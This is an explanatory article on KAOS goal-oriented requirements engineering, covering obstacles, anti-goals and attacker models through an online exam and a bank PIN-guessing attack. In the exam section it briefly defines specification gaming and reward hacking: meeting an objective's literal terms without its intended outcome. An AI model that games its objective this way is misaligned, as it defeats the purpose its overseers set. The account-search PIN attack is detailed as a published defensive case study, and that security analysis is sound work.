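# Anti-goals: modelling attackers, self-interested agents and specification-gaming AI in goal-oriented requirements engineering

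## Goals, agents and obstacles

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, what its software must do, and what must be true of the people and things around it. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, analysts write down the system's purposes as goals and break each goal into smaller ones, until each is something one person, device or program can achieve alone. Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium developed KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), an established method of this kind, from the early 1990s onwards.

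Goals in a first draft are usually unrealistic. They may assume, for example, that reviewers always return papers on time or that ambulances never get stuck in traffic. KAOS therefore pairs goals with obstacles, which are conditions that make a goal fail. Many obstacles are accidental, but others exist because an attacker wants the goal to fail. An attacker's goal of this kind is called an anti-goal.

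### Goals and who is responsible for them

A goal is a statement of what a system should bring about, where "system" means the software together with its surroundings. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* (2007) gives the example of train doors that must stay closed while the train is moving. The control software cannot do this alone because it needs sensors to measure the speed and actuators to move the doors. The software, sensors and actuators are all agents, which are active components of the system that can monitor some conditions and control others. Agents can be people, devices or programs. The term refers to a role, such as train driver, not the individual who fills it.

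Goals are prescriptive, so people can negotiate over them, rank them or weaken them. Domain properties are descriptive and not negotiable, because they state what is true of the environment whatever the software does. For example, a train is moving if and only if its speed is not zero.

Breaking a goal into subgoals is refinement. The running example in van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* (2012) is an ambulance service whose top goal is that an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes of an incident report. An AND-refinement splits this into two subgoals: the service allocates an ambulance, and the allocated ambulance gets there in time. Both must hold for the parent goal to hold. More exactly, subgoals SG1 to SGn correctly refine a goal G when

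{SG1, …, SGn, Dom} ⊨ G

where Dom is the set of known domain properties and ⊨ means "entails". The subgoals must also be consistent with each other and with Dom, and none of them may be superfluous.

A goal can have more than one such refinement, each sufficient by itself, and the choice among them is an OR-refinement. The automatic handbrake in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* could release when the driver presses a button, when the driver speaks a command, or when the software infers from the motor that the driver wants to start. These are different designs, and they put the boundary between software and driver in different places.

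Each goal at the bottom of the tree belongs to a single agent. If that agent is part of the software under construction, the goal is a requirement. If the agent belongs to the environment, the goal is an expectation (called an "assumption" in earlier papers), and the software cannot enforce it. One expectation is that passengers leave the train when the doors open at their destination. The analyst must then show that the requirements, expectations and domain properties together entail the goals at the top. Even correct software does not guarantee those goals if an expectation or a supposed domain property is false.

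### When refinement stops

Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002) gives a test for when to stop refining a goal. An agent can take on a goal only if it can monitor the conditions that the goal depends on and control the ones that the goal constrains. In the paper's example, the goal is that reverse thrust, the braking force of a landing aircraft's engines, becomes available when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot software cannot observe this movement, so the analyst uses the wheels as a stand-in and records that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. The autopilot cannot observe the wheels directly either, so the analyst adds a sensor that sends pulses exactly when the wheels turn. Refinement stops there, with the sensor responsible for the accuracy of the pulses and the autopilot for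 enabling reverse thrust when they arrive.

The two most obvious reasons why an agent cannot realise a goal are that it lacks the means of monitoring or the means of control. Letier and van Lamsweerde list three more: the goal may depend on future values, outside events may make it impossible, or it may have no deadline, so the agent could postpone it forever without violating it. They prove that these five reasons are exhaustive.

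Their definition also excludes assignments in which an agent can satisfy a goal only by restricting its own behaviour more than the goal demands. For example, a pump controller in a mine might have to switch the pump on when the water is high but have no reading of the water level. It could satisfy the goal only by leaving the pump running all the time, which the goal does not require, so the assignment fails the test.

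The rule can be hard to apply. Participants in *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI* (2024), a study of goal-oriented methods in software engineering courses, reported trouble telling when to stop refining goals. Some were confused that only the lowest goals in the tree can be requirements.

### What counts as an obstacle

Potts introduced the concept of an obstacle in 1995. Its formal treatment comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), and the technique is now old enough for a retrospective, which Letier and van Lamsweerde published in 2025 as *Obstacle Analysis in Requirements Engineering*. In the 2000 paper a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G when two things hold:

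1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. The obstacle, together with the domain properties, entails that the goal fails.
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false. The domain properties do not rule the obstacle out.

Without the second condition, an analyst could "find" obstacles that can never occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a device that must raise an alarm whenever it is running and the pressure is too low. A candidate obstacle is that the alarm stays silent at low pressure during start-up, and that at some moment the device is both running and starting up at low pressure. This entails that the goal fails, but the device cannot be running and starting up at once, so the obstacle can never occur. In their account, the second condition requires at least one possible scenario in which the obstacle occurs. Van Lamsweerde's 2007 overview lists this feasibility requirement as a separate, third condition.

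Finding obstacles need not depend on imagination. The main formal technique is regression, which works backwards from the failure of the goal through the domain properties. For a goal of the form "whenever C, then eventually T", the analyst

1. negates the goal, which gives "at some moment C, and from then on never T";
2. looks for a domain property that states a necessary condition N for T;
3. replaces "never T" by "never N", since without N there can be no T.

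The result is a more specific way for the goal to fail, and the analyst can repeat the last two steps on it.

One goal in the ambulance model is that once an ambulance is on the scene, the incident is eventually resolved. The negation of this goal is that an ambulance is on the scene and the incident stays unresolved. A domain property states that an incident is resolved only if injured people who need care receive it. Regressing the negation through this property gives the obstacle that an ambulance is on the scene and an injured person who needs care never receives it. Another property states that care at the scene depends on the right resources being in the vehicle. This gives a finer obstacle, that the ambulance arrives without what the patient needs. Refinement can stop here because someone who knows the service can judge how likely this obstacle is and what to do about it. When too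 few domain properties are listed for regression, the second step is to ask experts what has to be true for T to happen.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise starting the search for obstacles from the lowest goals in the tree, because it is easier to see how a specific goal can fail than a general one. An obstacle that is both likely and serious calls for a change to the model. The analyst may weaken the goal, add a requirement that prevents the failure or limits its effects, or give the goal to a different agent.

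### When a list of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles O1 to On is complete for a goal G when

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

so that if none of them occurs, the goal is certain to hold. The aircraft shows how much this depends on Dom. Van Lamsweerde and Letier take the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, and regress its negation through three known facts. Wheels turn only if they are out, only if nothing blocks them, and only if the plane is not aquaplaning, that is, sliding on a film of water. This gives three obstacles. Are there others? The three are complete only if the analyst also knows that wheels which are out and unblocked, on a plane that is not aquaplaning, do turn. If that fact is missing from Dom, a fourth obstacle may be waiting.

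The example is based on a real incident, the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have implicitly and wrongly assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

In *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012), Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues automated much of the search for obstacles. A model checker, which explores the possible behaviours of a model, produces one run in which the goal fails and one in which it holds. A learning program proposes conditions that cover the first run and exclude the second. The analyst picks one as an obstacle, the tool adds its negation to the background facts, and the cycle repeats until the set of obstacles is complete. The set is complete only relative to what the analysts have written down about the domain.

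*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) starts from the failures of machine-learning systems. Bennaceur and colleagues put a pedestrian detector and a braking controller into a driving simulator and generated scenarios to find violated requirements. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. In the goal model this became the obstacle "pedestrian size too small". A failure is included in the requirements analysis only if the scenario lies within the conditions for which the system is meant to work, a filter that serves much the same purpose as the second condition on obstacles. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to have found every failure that could occur in the real world, and such a claim would be hard to support given the limits on completeness.

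### An online exam

An invented case shows how an obstacle can defeat a goal although the software does everything it should. A professional body runs an online exam and issues certificates. Its goal is that only competent candidates hold one:

G: Certified ⇒ Competent

The software cannot take this goal on, because it cannot monitor competence. It can monitor a score, and it controls the certificates. So the analyst refines G into a requirement R on the software and a domain property D:

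R: Certified ⇒ Score ≥ 60%

D: Score ≥ 60% ⇒ Competent

R and D entail G, the software can realise R alone, and refinement stops.

Now negate G: some candidate holds a certificate and is not competent. Assume that the software works perfectly, so that R holds. Then this candidate must have scored 60% or more, and the obstacle is

O: for at least one candidate, Certified ∧ Score ≥ 60% ∧ ¬Competent

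or "passing score, not competent" for short. O contains the negation of G, so it satisfies the obstruction condition without help from any domain property. It is also compatible with R, since the candidate did score 60% or more. The goal fails and the software meets its requirement. (The certificate has to stay in the formula. R forbids certificates below 60% but does not oblige the software to issue any above it, and an incompetent candidate who passes and gets no certificate does the goal no harm.) O is in fact the only way for G to fail as long as R holds: the one other case is an incompetent candidate with a certificate and a score under 60%, and that takes a fault in the software.

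The second condition is harder to meet because D and O contradict each other. As long as D is counted as a domain property, O does not qualify as an obstacle, and the analysis reveals nothing wrong with the exam. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties in the strict sense, which always hold because of natural laws, from domain hypotheses, which also describe the environment but may fail. D, the claim that a score of 60% implies competence, is plainly a hypothesis. Once the analyst removes it from Dom, a single possible scenario is enough to establish O, such as a candidate passing by lucky guessing. On an exam of ten true-or-false questions, a candidate who guesses every answer has about a 38% chance of scoring 60% or more.

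The handbrake in *From Worlds to Machines* fails in the same way. The software releases the brake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to start. Air conditioning also makes the motor speed up, so on a hot day the brake may come off when the driver doesn't want to start, even though the software meets its specification.

The examiners could deal with the guesser by setting more questions, but they would still depend on the expectation that candidates answer without help, which the software cannot enforce. A candidate who knows nothing but has obtained the answers in advance satisfies the formula O, just as the lucky guesser does, because O does not depend on how the candidate got the score.

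AI researchers call this second candidate's conduct specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies another's homework to do well on an assignment. When the objective is a reward or a score, this behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

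## What makes an obstacle intentional

The obstacle "passing score, not competent" covers both a candidate who passes by lucky guessing and one who has bought the answers. KAOS analysts use an anti-goal to record that someone is trying to bring about an obstacle. The meaning of the term changed within a year of its introduction.

### Two definitions of an anti-goal

*From System Goals to Intruder Anti-Goals* (van Lamsweerde, Brohez and colleagues, 2003) defined anti-goals as the intentional obstacles to security goals. A security goal protects, for example, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something valuable. In the paper's example, a bank's goal is that no unauthorised person knows both the number and the PIN of an account. The negation of this goal, that some unauthorised person knows both, becomes an anti-goal when an attacker sets out to achieve it.

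In 2004, van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* widened "anti-goal" to mean the attacker's own goals, including malicious obstacles to security goals. Its abstract keeps the narrower sense, so the paper uses both meanings. The method had gone beyond the narrower sense from the start, since one of its steps in 2003 was already to ask why an attacker would want the negated security goal and to add the answer to the model as a "higher-level anti-goal".

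In the 2004 version of the bank example, a thief wants the number and PIN in order to have a means of payment, which the thief would use to steal money from accounts. "Money stolen from bank accounts" is not an obstacle to the confidentiality goal. Such an obstacle must entail, together with the domain properties, that an unauthorised person knows a number and its PIN, but a thief could also take the money by bribing a clerk. The 2003 definition therefore covers the thief's main goal only if the bank has stated some other security goal that the theft violates, while the 2004 definition covers it in any case.

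The system goal under attack does not have to be a security goal either. In another case study, of an online shop with a separate payment service, van Lamsweerde started by negating an ordinary functional goal, which gave the case where the shop sends the item and nobody pays for it.

Under the wider definition, the failure of the system's goal can be the attacker's purpose or a means to something else. A saboteur, such as a rival professional body that wanted to discredit the exam, would have "incompetent people hold certificates" at the top of its goal tree. A thief would have the failure lower down. This difference affects the choice of defence. If the bank made a stolen PIN useless for withdrawals, the thief would lose interest in PINs, but a saboteur who wanted to embarrass the bank could still publish them. If the bank instead made PINs harder to steal, the thief might turn to the clerk.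 The analyst can identify this route by asking why the thief wants a PIN, since the thief's higher goal can have several alternative refinements.

A system can also fail as a side effect of something its attacker wanted. In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) give the example of Robert Morris, who released the Internet Worm, a self-spreading program, apparently as an experiment without serious malicious intent. The worm caused millions of dollars of damage, far more than the experiment was worth to Morris. They conclude that security is not a zero-sum game like football, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

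These cases suggest that an obstacle is intentional if it appears in some agent's goal tree, either at the top as an end or lower down as a means. Neither the 2003 nor the 2004 paper states the test in this form, but it follows from the wider definition. The saboteur and the thief both meet it. Morris does not meet it if he neither wanted the damage nor needed it for the experiment, even though he released the worm deliberately.

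Haley and colleagues use intention to separate security, which concerns harm caused by an attacker, from safety, which concerns harm caused by accident. For example, it is a safety problem if an aircraft component may fail by itself, and a security problem if someone could make it fail. They admit that the distinction is sometimes uncomfortable, and they list definitions of security that don't depend on intention, such as one based only on the absence of unauthorised access to a system's state. An investigator can usually establish whether access was authorised more easily than what the intruder wanted, but this definition is less useful for predicting what an intruder will try next.

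### Why ordinary obstacle analysis is too weak

Obstacle analysis can already produce trees of ways in which a security goal might fail. Van Lamsweerde gives four reasons why this is not enough when somebody is trying to make the goal fail:

1. The analysis does not capture the goals behind malicious obstacles, so the analyst cannot use them to guide the search for more specific ones.
2. It contains no model of the attackers or their capabilities, meaning the operations they can perform and the things they can monitor or control.
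3. It does not represent software vulnerabilities explicitly, so the analyst cannot reason about them or derive them.
4. It may give quite different estimates of how likely and how serious an obstacle is.

His example for the fourth reason is an air traffic control component that helps keep aircraft from hitting the ground. One obstacle is several planes crashing into adjacent buildings at almost the same time. In an ordinary analysis, analysts might miss this obstacle or rate it extremely unlikely. They might reach a totally different conclusion if they included terrorists, whose goal is to cause major damage to symbols of economic power.

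The online exam shows the size of the effect in numbers. Suppose it has 20 questions with four options each, and the pass mark is 12, which is again 60%. A candidate who guesses every answer has a 1 in 4 chance on each question, so the probability of passing is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, k) · (1/4)^k · (3/4)^(20−k), summed over k = 12 to 20, ≈ 0.0009

or about once in 1,000 tries. An analyst who has only guessers in mind could reasonably ignore the obstacle. A candidate who has bought the answers passes almost every time. Even if the leaked paper covers only ten of the questions, the buyer needs just two correct guesses among the other ten, and gets them about 76% of the time.

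A defence against chance may also do nothing to stop someone with a plan. Doubling the exam to 40 questions, with a pass mark of 24, cuts the guesser's chance of passing to about 3 in a million, but makes no difference to someone who has all 40 answers.

Intention can also link events that would otherwise be independent. If two people guess their way through the 20-question exam, the chance that both pass is less than one in a million, because their small probabilities multiply, but two people who buy the same leaked paper will nearly always both pass. Similarly, in the aircraft example, one plan can cause several crashes into neighbouring buildings, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the crashes were accidental.

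The guesser may want the certificate as much as the buyer does. The wish changes the estimate only when combined with the means, so the second item on van Lamsweerde's list, the attacker's capabilities, matters as much as the first. The estimate also depends on how many people have both. If 10,000 incompetent candidates guess, about nine pass. If one in a hundred buys the answers instead, about a hundred more pass, and nearly all the undeserved certificates go to buyers.

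Haley and colleagues appear to question whether the model needs attackers. They argue that an analyst can generally evaluate the possible harm to an asset without reference to any particular attacker, because an attacker's gains need not match the owner's losses. This is plausible for severity, since an unqualified surgeon with a certificate is equally dangerous whether the certificate came from luck or from fraud. The exam figures concern likelihood, which depends heavily on the attacker. Their argument is therefore compatible with modelling attackers to estimate likelihood, although such estimates are hard to obtain. Nobody publishes the share of candidates who buy answers, and van Lamsweerde left the use of probabilities in anti-models as an open problem.

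### How the attacker's model mirrors the system's

An anti-model contains the attackers, their goals and capabilities, and the weaknesses they can use. Van Lamsweerde builds it on what he calls a duality principle, in which each main concept in the system model has a counterpart in the anti-model. The right-hand column below applies the principle to the exam.

| System model | Anti-model | In the exam |
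|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anti-goal | An incompetent candidate holds a certificate |
| Requirement, assigned to the software being built | Anti-requirement, assigned to the attacker | The candidate learns the answers from an earlier sitting and enters them |
| Expectation, assigned to an agent in the environment | Vulnerability, assigned to the attacked software | The software reuses questions from earlier sittings |
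| Software service | Attacker capability | Buying, memorising and entering answers |

Expectations are paired with vulnerabilities because the attacker's position is the reverse of the software's. The exam software relies on candidates to answer without help, while the attacker relies on the software. The "anti-machine" is what the attacker controls, and the "anti-environment" is everything else, including the attacked software. The buyer needs the software to reuse its questions but cannot make it do so, so to the buyer the reuse is an expectation about the environment.

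The buyer negates the goal at the top of the tree, and the anti-requirements at the bottom are ordinary actions such as paying someone and learning a list by heart. An anti-requirement is not the negation of a requirement. Negating the exam software's requirement would describe faulty software, but the buyer depends on software that works properly, since buying answers is worthwhile only if a score of 60% reliably leads to a certificate.

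The analyst has some freedom in deciding what counts as a vulnerability. In the 2003 bank example, van Lamsweerde and colleagues reported that the attack needed no vulnerability in the bank's software. The 2004 version models the same attack but treats the software as vulnerable because it allows repeated checks of PINs against account numbers. Listing this vulnerability separately gives the designers something specific to remove.

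Li, Horkoff and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Attack Strategies through Anti-Goal Refinement* that security protections are also obstacles from the attacker's point of view. An invigilator is an obstacle to the buyer, just as the buyer's passing score is an obstacle to the examiners. But the examiners have the harder task, because they must deal with every refinement of the anti-goal that is likely enough to matter, while the buyer needs only one that works.

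### Other ways of recording an attack

Several notations for attacks existed before anti-goals, and many more have appeared since. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, counted more than 30 methods that break an attack down in a tree or a similar graph. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, classified 70 kinds of attack graph, partly by whether they represent the attacker, the defender or both.

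The anti-model most closely resembles the attack tree. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and splits it into alternatives (OR) or steps that are all necessary (AND). To open a safe, a burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. Each leaf can carry a value such as a cost. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If better pay raised the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would cost $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to threaten that person.

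Kordy and colleagues note that anti-models include no quantitative analysis. An attack tree, however, does not represent the attacker. Schneier tells the analyst to combine it with separate knowledge of who the attackers are, since organised criminals may offer bribes and bored graduate students usually will not. The tree is also not tied to a model of what the system is for. Schneier's method is to think of all the attacks against a goal, add them to the tree, and then ask someone else to think of more. The root of an obstacle tree, by contrast, is the negation of a goal that the analyst has already written down, and the analyst can derive the branches by regression.

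Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that there are several sensible criteria for when an attack achieves the attacker's goal at the root of an attack tree. In the exam example, the buyer could count as successful on passing, on receiving the certificate, or only on keeping it after an audit.

Some notations put accidents and attacks in one tree. Kordy and colleagues describe extended fault trees, whose lowest events can be random failures or attack steps, and which give the probability of the root event. The lucky guess and the bought answers could then be two branches under one failure. Such a tree shows the cause of each branch but not the attacker's goal, so it doesn't help find the attacker's next option.

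A misuse case is a story rather than a tree. Use cases describe how someone uses a system to get something done, and Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, defines a misuse case as a use case from the point of view of an actor hostile to the system. For the exam, the story might be that a candidate contacts a seller, pays, learns the answers, sits the exam and passes. Examiners with no training in logic can read this and object to it, which is an advantage over a formula. Haley and colleagues object that such cases show what a system must not permit in specific situations but not in general. For example, a misuse case about a seller of answers does not reveal the threat of a stand-in who sits the exam under the candidate's name. Torabi Dashti and Radomirović, in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, describe a further problem, "orphan" misuse cases, which largely ignore the particular system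 under analysis.

The word "anti-requirement" has two meanings. Crook and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for the requirements of malicious users. Lin, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2004) build on that meaning in *Using Abuse Frames to Bound the Scope of Security Problems*. An abuse frame is a diagram of a malicious user, an asset and the machine between them, together with an anti-requirement that specifies the undesirable effect on the asset. Van Lamsweerde would call this effect an anti-goal and place it near the top of the tree. His anti-requirements are at the bottom and state what the attacker does. For the exam, an anti-requirement in an abuse frame would be "an incompetent candidate is certified", whereas van Lamsweerde's would be "the candidate learns the answers and enters them".

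Abuse frames help an analyst limit how much of a system to consider at once. Lin and colleagues divide a traffic light system into the part that controls the lights and the part in which an operator edits the light sequence. The anti-requirement for the first part is an undesirable sequence of lights, and for the second it is unauthorised editing by an operator whom they assume to be malicious. An analyst can study the editor before anyone has settled the requirements for the controller. The frame does not cover why the operator would want to change the sequence. Lin and colleagues even allow the analyst to leave out the malicious user if the threat does not need one to take an active part, whereas an anti-goal in the 2004 sense must have an owner.

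### Whether an anti-goal is just a goal

Li and colleagues regard anti-goals as simply goals from the attacker's viewpoint, so they model the attacker's aims as ordinary goals and see no need for a new concept.

Anti-goals and ordinary obstacles share much of their formal apparatus, including the condition for a correct refinement and the test for when to stop refining. Van Lamsweerde writes that security requires no additional abstractions in the modelling language. Attackers are malicious agents in the environment, threats are obstacles they set up on purpose, and the existing KAOS software tools can handle both.

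An analyst who puts the attacker's goals and the system's goals in the same model has to record whose goal each one is. For example, the examiners want every certificate holder to be competent, while the buyer wants a certificate without being competent. No system can satisfy both, so the model would be inconsistent if the analyst entered them as ordinary goals of the same system.

Ownership also determines what to do with a goal at the bottom of the tree. Suppose the professional body wants to compare results from year to year, so it requires the software to reuse some questions. "The software reuses questions from earlier sittings" is now a requirement in the system model, which gives the developers a reason to implement it, and a vulnerability in the anti-model, which gives them a reason to remove it. The statement has the same logical form and the same responsible agent in both models,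 so neither distinguishes the requirement from the vulnerability.

Li and colleagues are therefore right that an anti-goal is not a new kind of statement. They avoid the inconsistency by giving the attacker a separate model, where every goal has the same owner and needs no label. An analyst who wants both sides in one model needs a label for the attacker's goals, and "anti-goal" is a convenient one. Which goals get the label depends on the system under analysis. For the seller of exam answers, the examiners' goal of catching buyers would be the anti-goal.

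## How an anti-model is built

Analysts build the anti-model alongside the system model. The system model gives them the goals that an attacker might want to defeat, and they add new requirements to it once they know how an attack would work. In 2004, van Lamsweerde divided the construction of an anti-model into six steps:

1. Negate the system's security goals to get the first anti-goals.
2. For each anti-goal, ask who could benefit from it. The answers are classes of attackers.
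3. For each class of attacker, ask why they would want the anti-goal. The answers are higher-level anti-goals, which may have other refinements and so reveal other threats.
4. Refine the anti-goals until each one at the bottom is either an anti-requirement, which the attacker can carry out alone, or a vulnerability, which the attacked software makes true.
5. Work out from the anti-goals what the attacker must be able to monitor and control.
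6. Match each anti-requirement to the attacker's capabilities, such as guessing, eavesdropping or impersonation.

Each step uses results from earlier ones, but in practice analysts move back and forth between them. They choose countermeasures afterwards.

### Patterns for security goals

Step 1 needs security goals, and the analyst may not have written any down yet. Van Lamsweerde supplies patterns for them, which are general goals with blanks for the information at stake and for what counts as authorisation. The analyst looks for sensitive objects in the system model and fills in the blanks. Four of the patterns are:

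| Pattern | What it requires | A violation at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised agents know the information | A stranger knows an account number and its PIN |
| Privacy | Anyone who knows information belonging to someone else has the owner's authorisation | An employee reads a customer's statements without the customer's permission |
| Integrity | Information changes only if the agent controlling it is authorised, and only to a correct value | A stranger alters a balance, or a clerk enters the wrong amount |
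| Availability | An authorised agent who needs the information can use it within a set time | A customer cannot log in on the day a bill is due |

Confidentiality goals concern what people know, so van Lamsweerde adds an epistemic operator to the logic, meaning an operator for knowledge. An agent a knows a property P if a has P in memory and P is true:

Knows(a, P) ≡ Belief(a, P) ∧ P

A second operator covers knowing the value of something, such as a PIN. Agent a knows the value of x if there is some v such that a knows that x equals v:

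KnowsV(a, x) ≡ ∃v: Knows(a, x = v)

Under this definition of knowledge, the origin of a belief does not matter, so a thief who guesses a PIN correctly and believes the guess knows the PIN. The definition suits a bank because a PIN works however the thief got it. The analyst must still add domain facts that specify when information enters or leaves an agent's memory.

The confidentiality pattern, for every agent a and object ob, is

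¬Authorised(a, ob.Info) ⇒ ¬KnowsV(a, ob.Info)

where ⇒ means that the implication holds at all times. In words, no agent without authorisation ever knows the value of the information.

This pattern protects only the exact value. A thief who knows the first three digits of a four-digit PIN does not know its value, so the goal still holds. But only ten PINs remain possible, and three attempts give the thief a 30% chance of guessing the right one. De Landtsheer and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning About Confidentiality at Requirements Engineering Time*, describe the same problem for an electronic purse, a bank card that stores money. Someone who knows the balance is between $99 and $101 does not violate the goal, but can decide whether the card is worth stealing.

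They therefore built a catalogue of 30 patterns, which combines six degrees of secrecy with five conditions on how long the secret must last. The strictest degree requires that an unauthorised agent cannot rule out any value at all:

∀v: ¬Knows(a, x ≠ v)

For a PIN this is too strict, because every rejected login rules out one value. De Landtsheer and van Lamsweerde's checking tool found a similar leak in the electronic purse. If a seller enters 4, the buyer confirms it and no payment follows, the seller can conclude that the balance is below 4. A bank that rejects wrong PINs has to accept that a thief learns a little from each attempt, so it must limit the number of attempts.

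### Finding the thief's goals

In the bank example, the only people authorised to know an account's details are its owner, the owner's proxy and the account's manager.

Authorised(p, acc) ≡ Owner(p, acc) ∨ Proxy(p, acc) ∨ Manager(p, acc)

The sensitive information is the account number together with the PIN. Filling in the confidentiality pattern gives this goal, for every person p and account acc:

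¬Authorised(p, acc) ⇒ ¬[KnowsV(p, acc.Number) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.PIN)]

The goal allows an unauthorised person to know one of the two. Customers have to give their account numbers to anyone who will pay them, so a goal of keeping the number itself secret would be unrealistic.

Step 1 negates the goal. "At all times, for every person and account" becomes "at some time, for some person and account", and the implication becomes a conjunction:

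◊ ∃p, acc: ¬Authorised(p, acc) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.Number) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.PIN)

The symbol ◊ means "at some time in the future". The anti-goal is true if even one unauthorised person knows the details of one account at one moment.

In step 2, van Lamsweerde asks who could benefit. His answers include a thief, a hacker and the bank's quality assurance team, presumably because testers also try to break in. He continues with the thief. Step 3 gives the higher anti-goals already described, which are to have a means of payment and, above that, to steal money from accounts.

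The analyst can then work downwards again from these higher anti-goals. Van Lamsweerde does so with a refinement pattern called the milestone pattern. To get from a starting condition C to a target T, an agent can first reach an intermediate condition M:

C ⇒ ◊M and M ⇒ ◊T together entail C ⇒ ◊T

Applying the pattern to the means of payment gives two anti-goals besides knowing an account number and its PIN. The thief must also know which bank to attack and how that bank structures its account numbers. Neither anti-goal violates the confidentiality goal, so an analyst who only refined the negated goal could overlook them.

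### Searching for a PIN or for an account

Step 4 starts from the negated confidentiality goal. The analyst asks what would be sufficient, in the domain, for an unauthorised person to know both the number and the PIN. Van Lamsweerde finds two domain properties:

D1: ¬Authorised(p, acc) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.Number) ∧ ∃x [Found(p, x) ∧ Matching(x, acc.Number)] ⇒ KnowsV(p, acc.Number) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.PIN)

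D2: ¬Authorised(p, acc) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.PIN) ∧ ∃y [Found(p, y) ∧ Matching(acc.PIN, y)] ⇒ KnowsV(p, acc.Number) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.PIN)

According to D1, a person who knows an account number and finds the matching PIN knows both. According to D2, a person who knows a PIN and finds a matching account number also knows both.

The analyst can now regress the anti-goal through each property, as with obstacles. The anti-goal contains the right-hand side of D1, "p knows the number and the PIN", so the analyst replaces that part with D1's left-hand side, which implies it.

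The result is a more specific anti-goal:

◊ ∃p, acc: ¬Authorised(p, acc) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.Number) ∧ ∃x [Found(p, x) ∧ Matching(x, acc.Number)]

Regression through D2 gives its mirror image:

◊ ∃p, acc: ¬Authorised(p, acc) ∧ KnowsV(p, acc.PIN) ∧ ∃y [Found(p, y) ∧ Matching(acc.PIN, y)]

The thief can pick one account and search for its PIN, or pick one PIN and search for an account that uses it. Either is sufficient for the original anti-goal, so the two form an OR-refinement. Refining each branch further leads to things the thief can do and a weakness the thief needs.

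| | PIN search | Account search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | An account number | A PIN |
| Anti-requirements on the thief | Check a PIN against the number; if it does not match, check another PIN | Check an account number against the PIN; if it does not match, check another number |
| Vulnerability of the bank's software | It allows repeated checks of PINs against one account number | It allows repeated checks of account numbers against one PIN |

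Although the formulas are symmetric, in practice the thief needs a real account number for the PIN search but doesn't need to steal a PIN for the account search, because almost any four digits will do. There are only 10,000 four-digit PINs, so at a bank with 100,000 customers each PIN belongs to about ten of them on average.

Shared PINs also make D2 slightly too strong. If two accounts have the same PIN, the thief may find one account's number without knowing the other's. This doesn't affect the anti-goal, which requires only one account.

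The two branches leave out other ways to get a number and a PIN. For example, a thief could watch a customer type the PIN. To derive that attack, the analyst would need another domain property, such as "anyone who sees a PIN being typed knows it". Like a list of obstacles, an anti-model is complete only relative to the facts the analyst has written down.

### Why a limit of three attempts stops only one search

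A thief who could try all 10,000 possible PINs would be certain to find the right one, but banks commonly lock an account after three wrong attempts. Three different guesses on one account have a 0.03% chance of success. In his 2007 description of the example, van Lamsweerde treats the PIN search as unrealisable because banking systems already exclude the vulnerability it depends on.

The account search avoids the limit because the software counts failures separately for each account. A thief who tries the PIN 4821 once on each of 10,000 accounts causes at most one failure per account, so no counter reaches three. If customers' PINs are random and independent, each attempt fails with probability 9,999/10,000, and the probability of at least one success is

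1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The expected number of successes is exactly one. With 30,000 accounts, the probability of at least one success rises to about 95%.

A stricter limit would not solve the problem. If the bank locked each account after one wrong PIN, a thief who tried 10,000 accounts would still have a 63% chance of guessing at least one PIN, and would lock nearly all the accounts. Under the usual limit of three, the thief can try two PINs on each account without locking it, which raises the chance to about 86%.

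The account search is a real attack. In *Statistical Attack Against Virtual Banks*, Dos Santos (2000) reported that it had succeeded against a large multinational bank in November 1998, during a penetration test (an attack that a system's owner commissions to find weaknesses in it). The attack did not depend on any flaw in web technology and used only steps that the bank considered legitimate. Van Lamsweerde knew of the attack when he worked out the example, and in 2003 he and his colleagues called their derivation a rational reconstruction.

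According to dos Santos, the thief's chance of success depends on the ratio of possible PINs to customers. With six-digit PINs, one attempt on each of 10,000 accounts has only about a 1% chance of success, and the thief needs a million accounts to get back to 63%. A thief can find more accounts by attacking several banks at once, which also gets around protections that each bank applies individually.

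Customers who choose their own PINs make the search easier. If one customer in 100 chose 1234, a thief who tried that PIN on one account after another would need only about 100 accounts on average to find a match.

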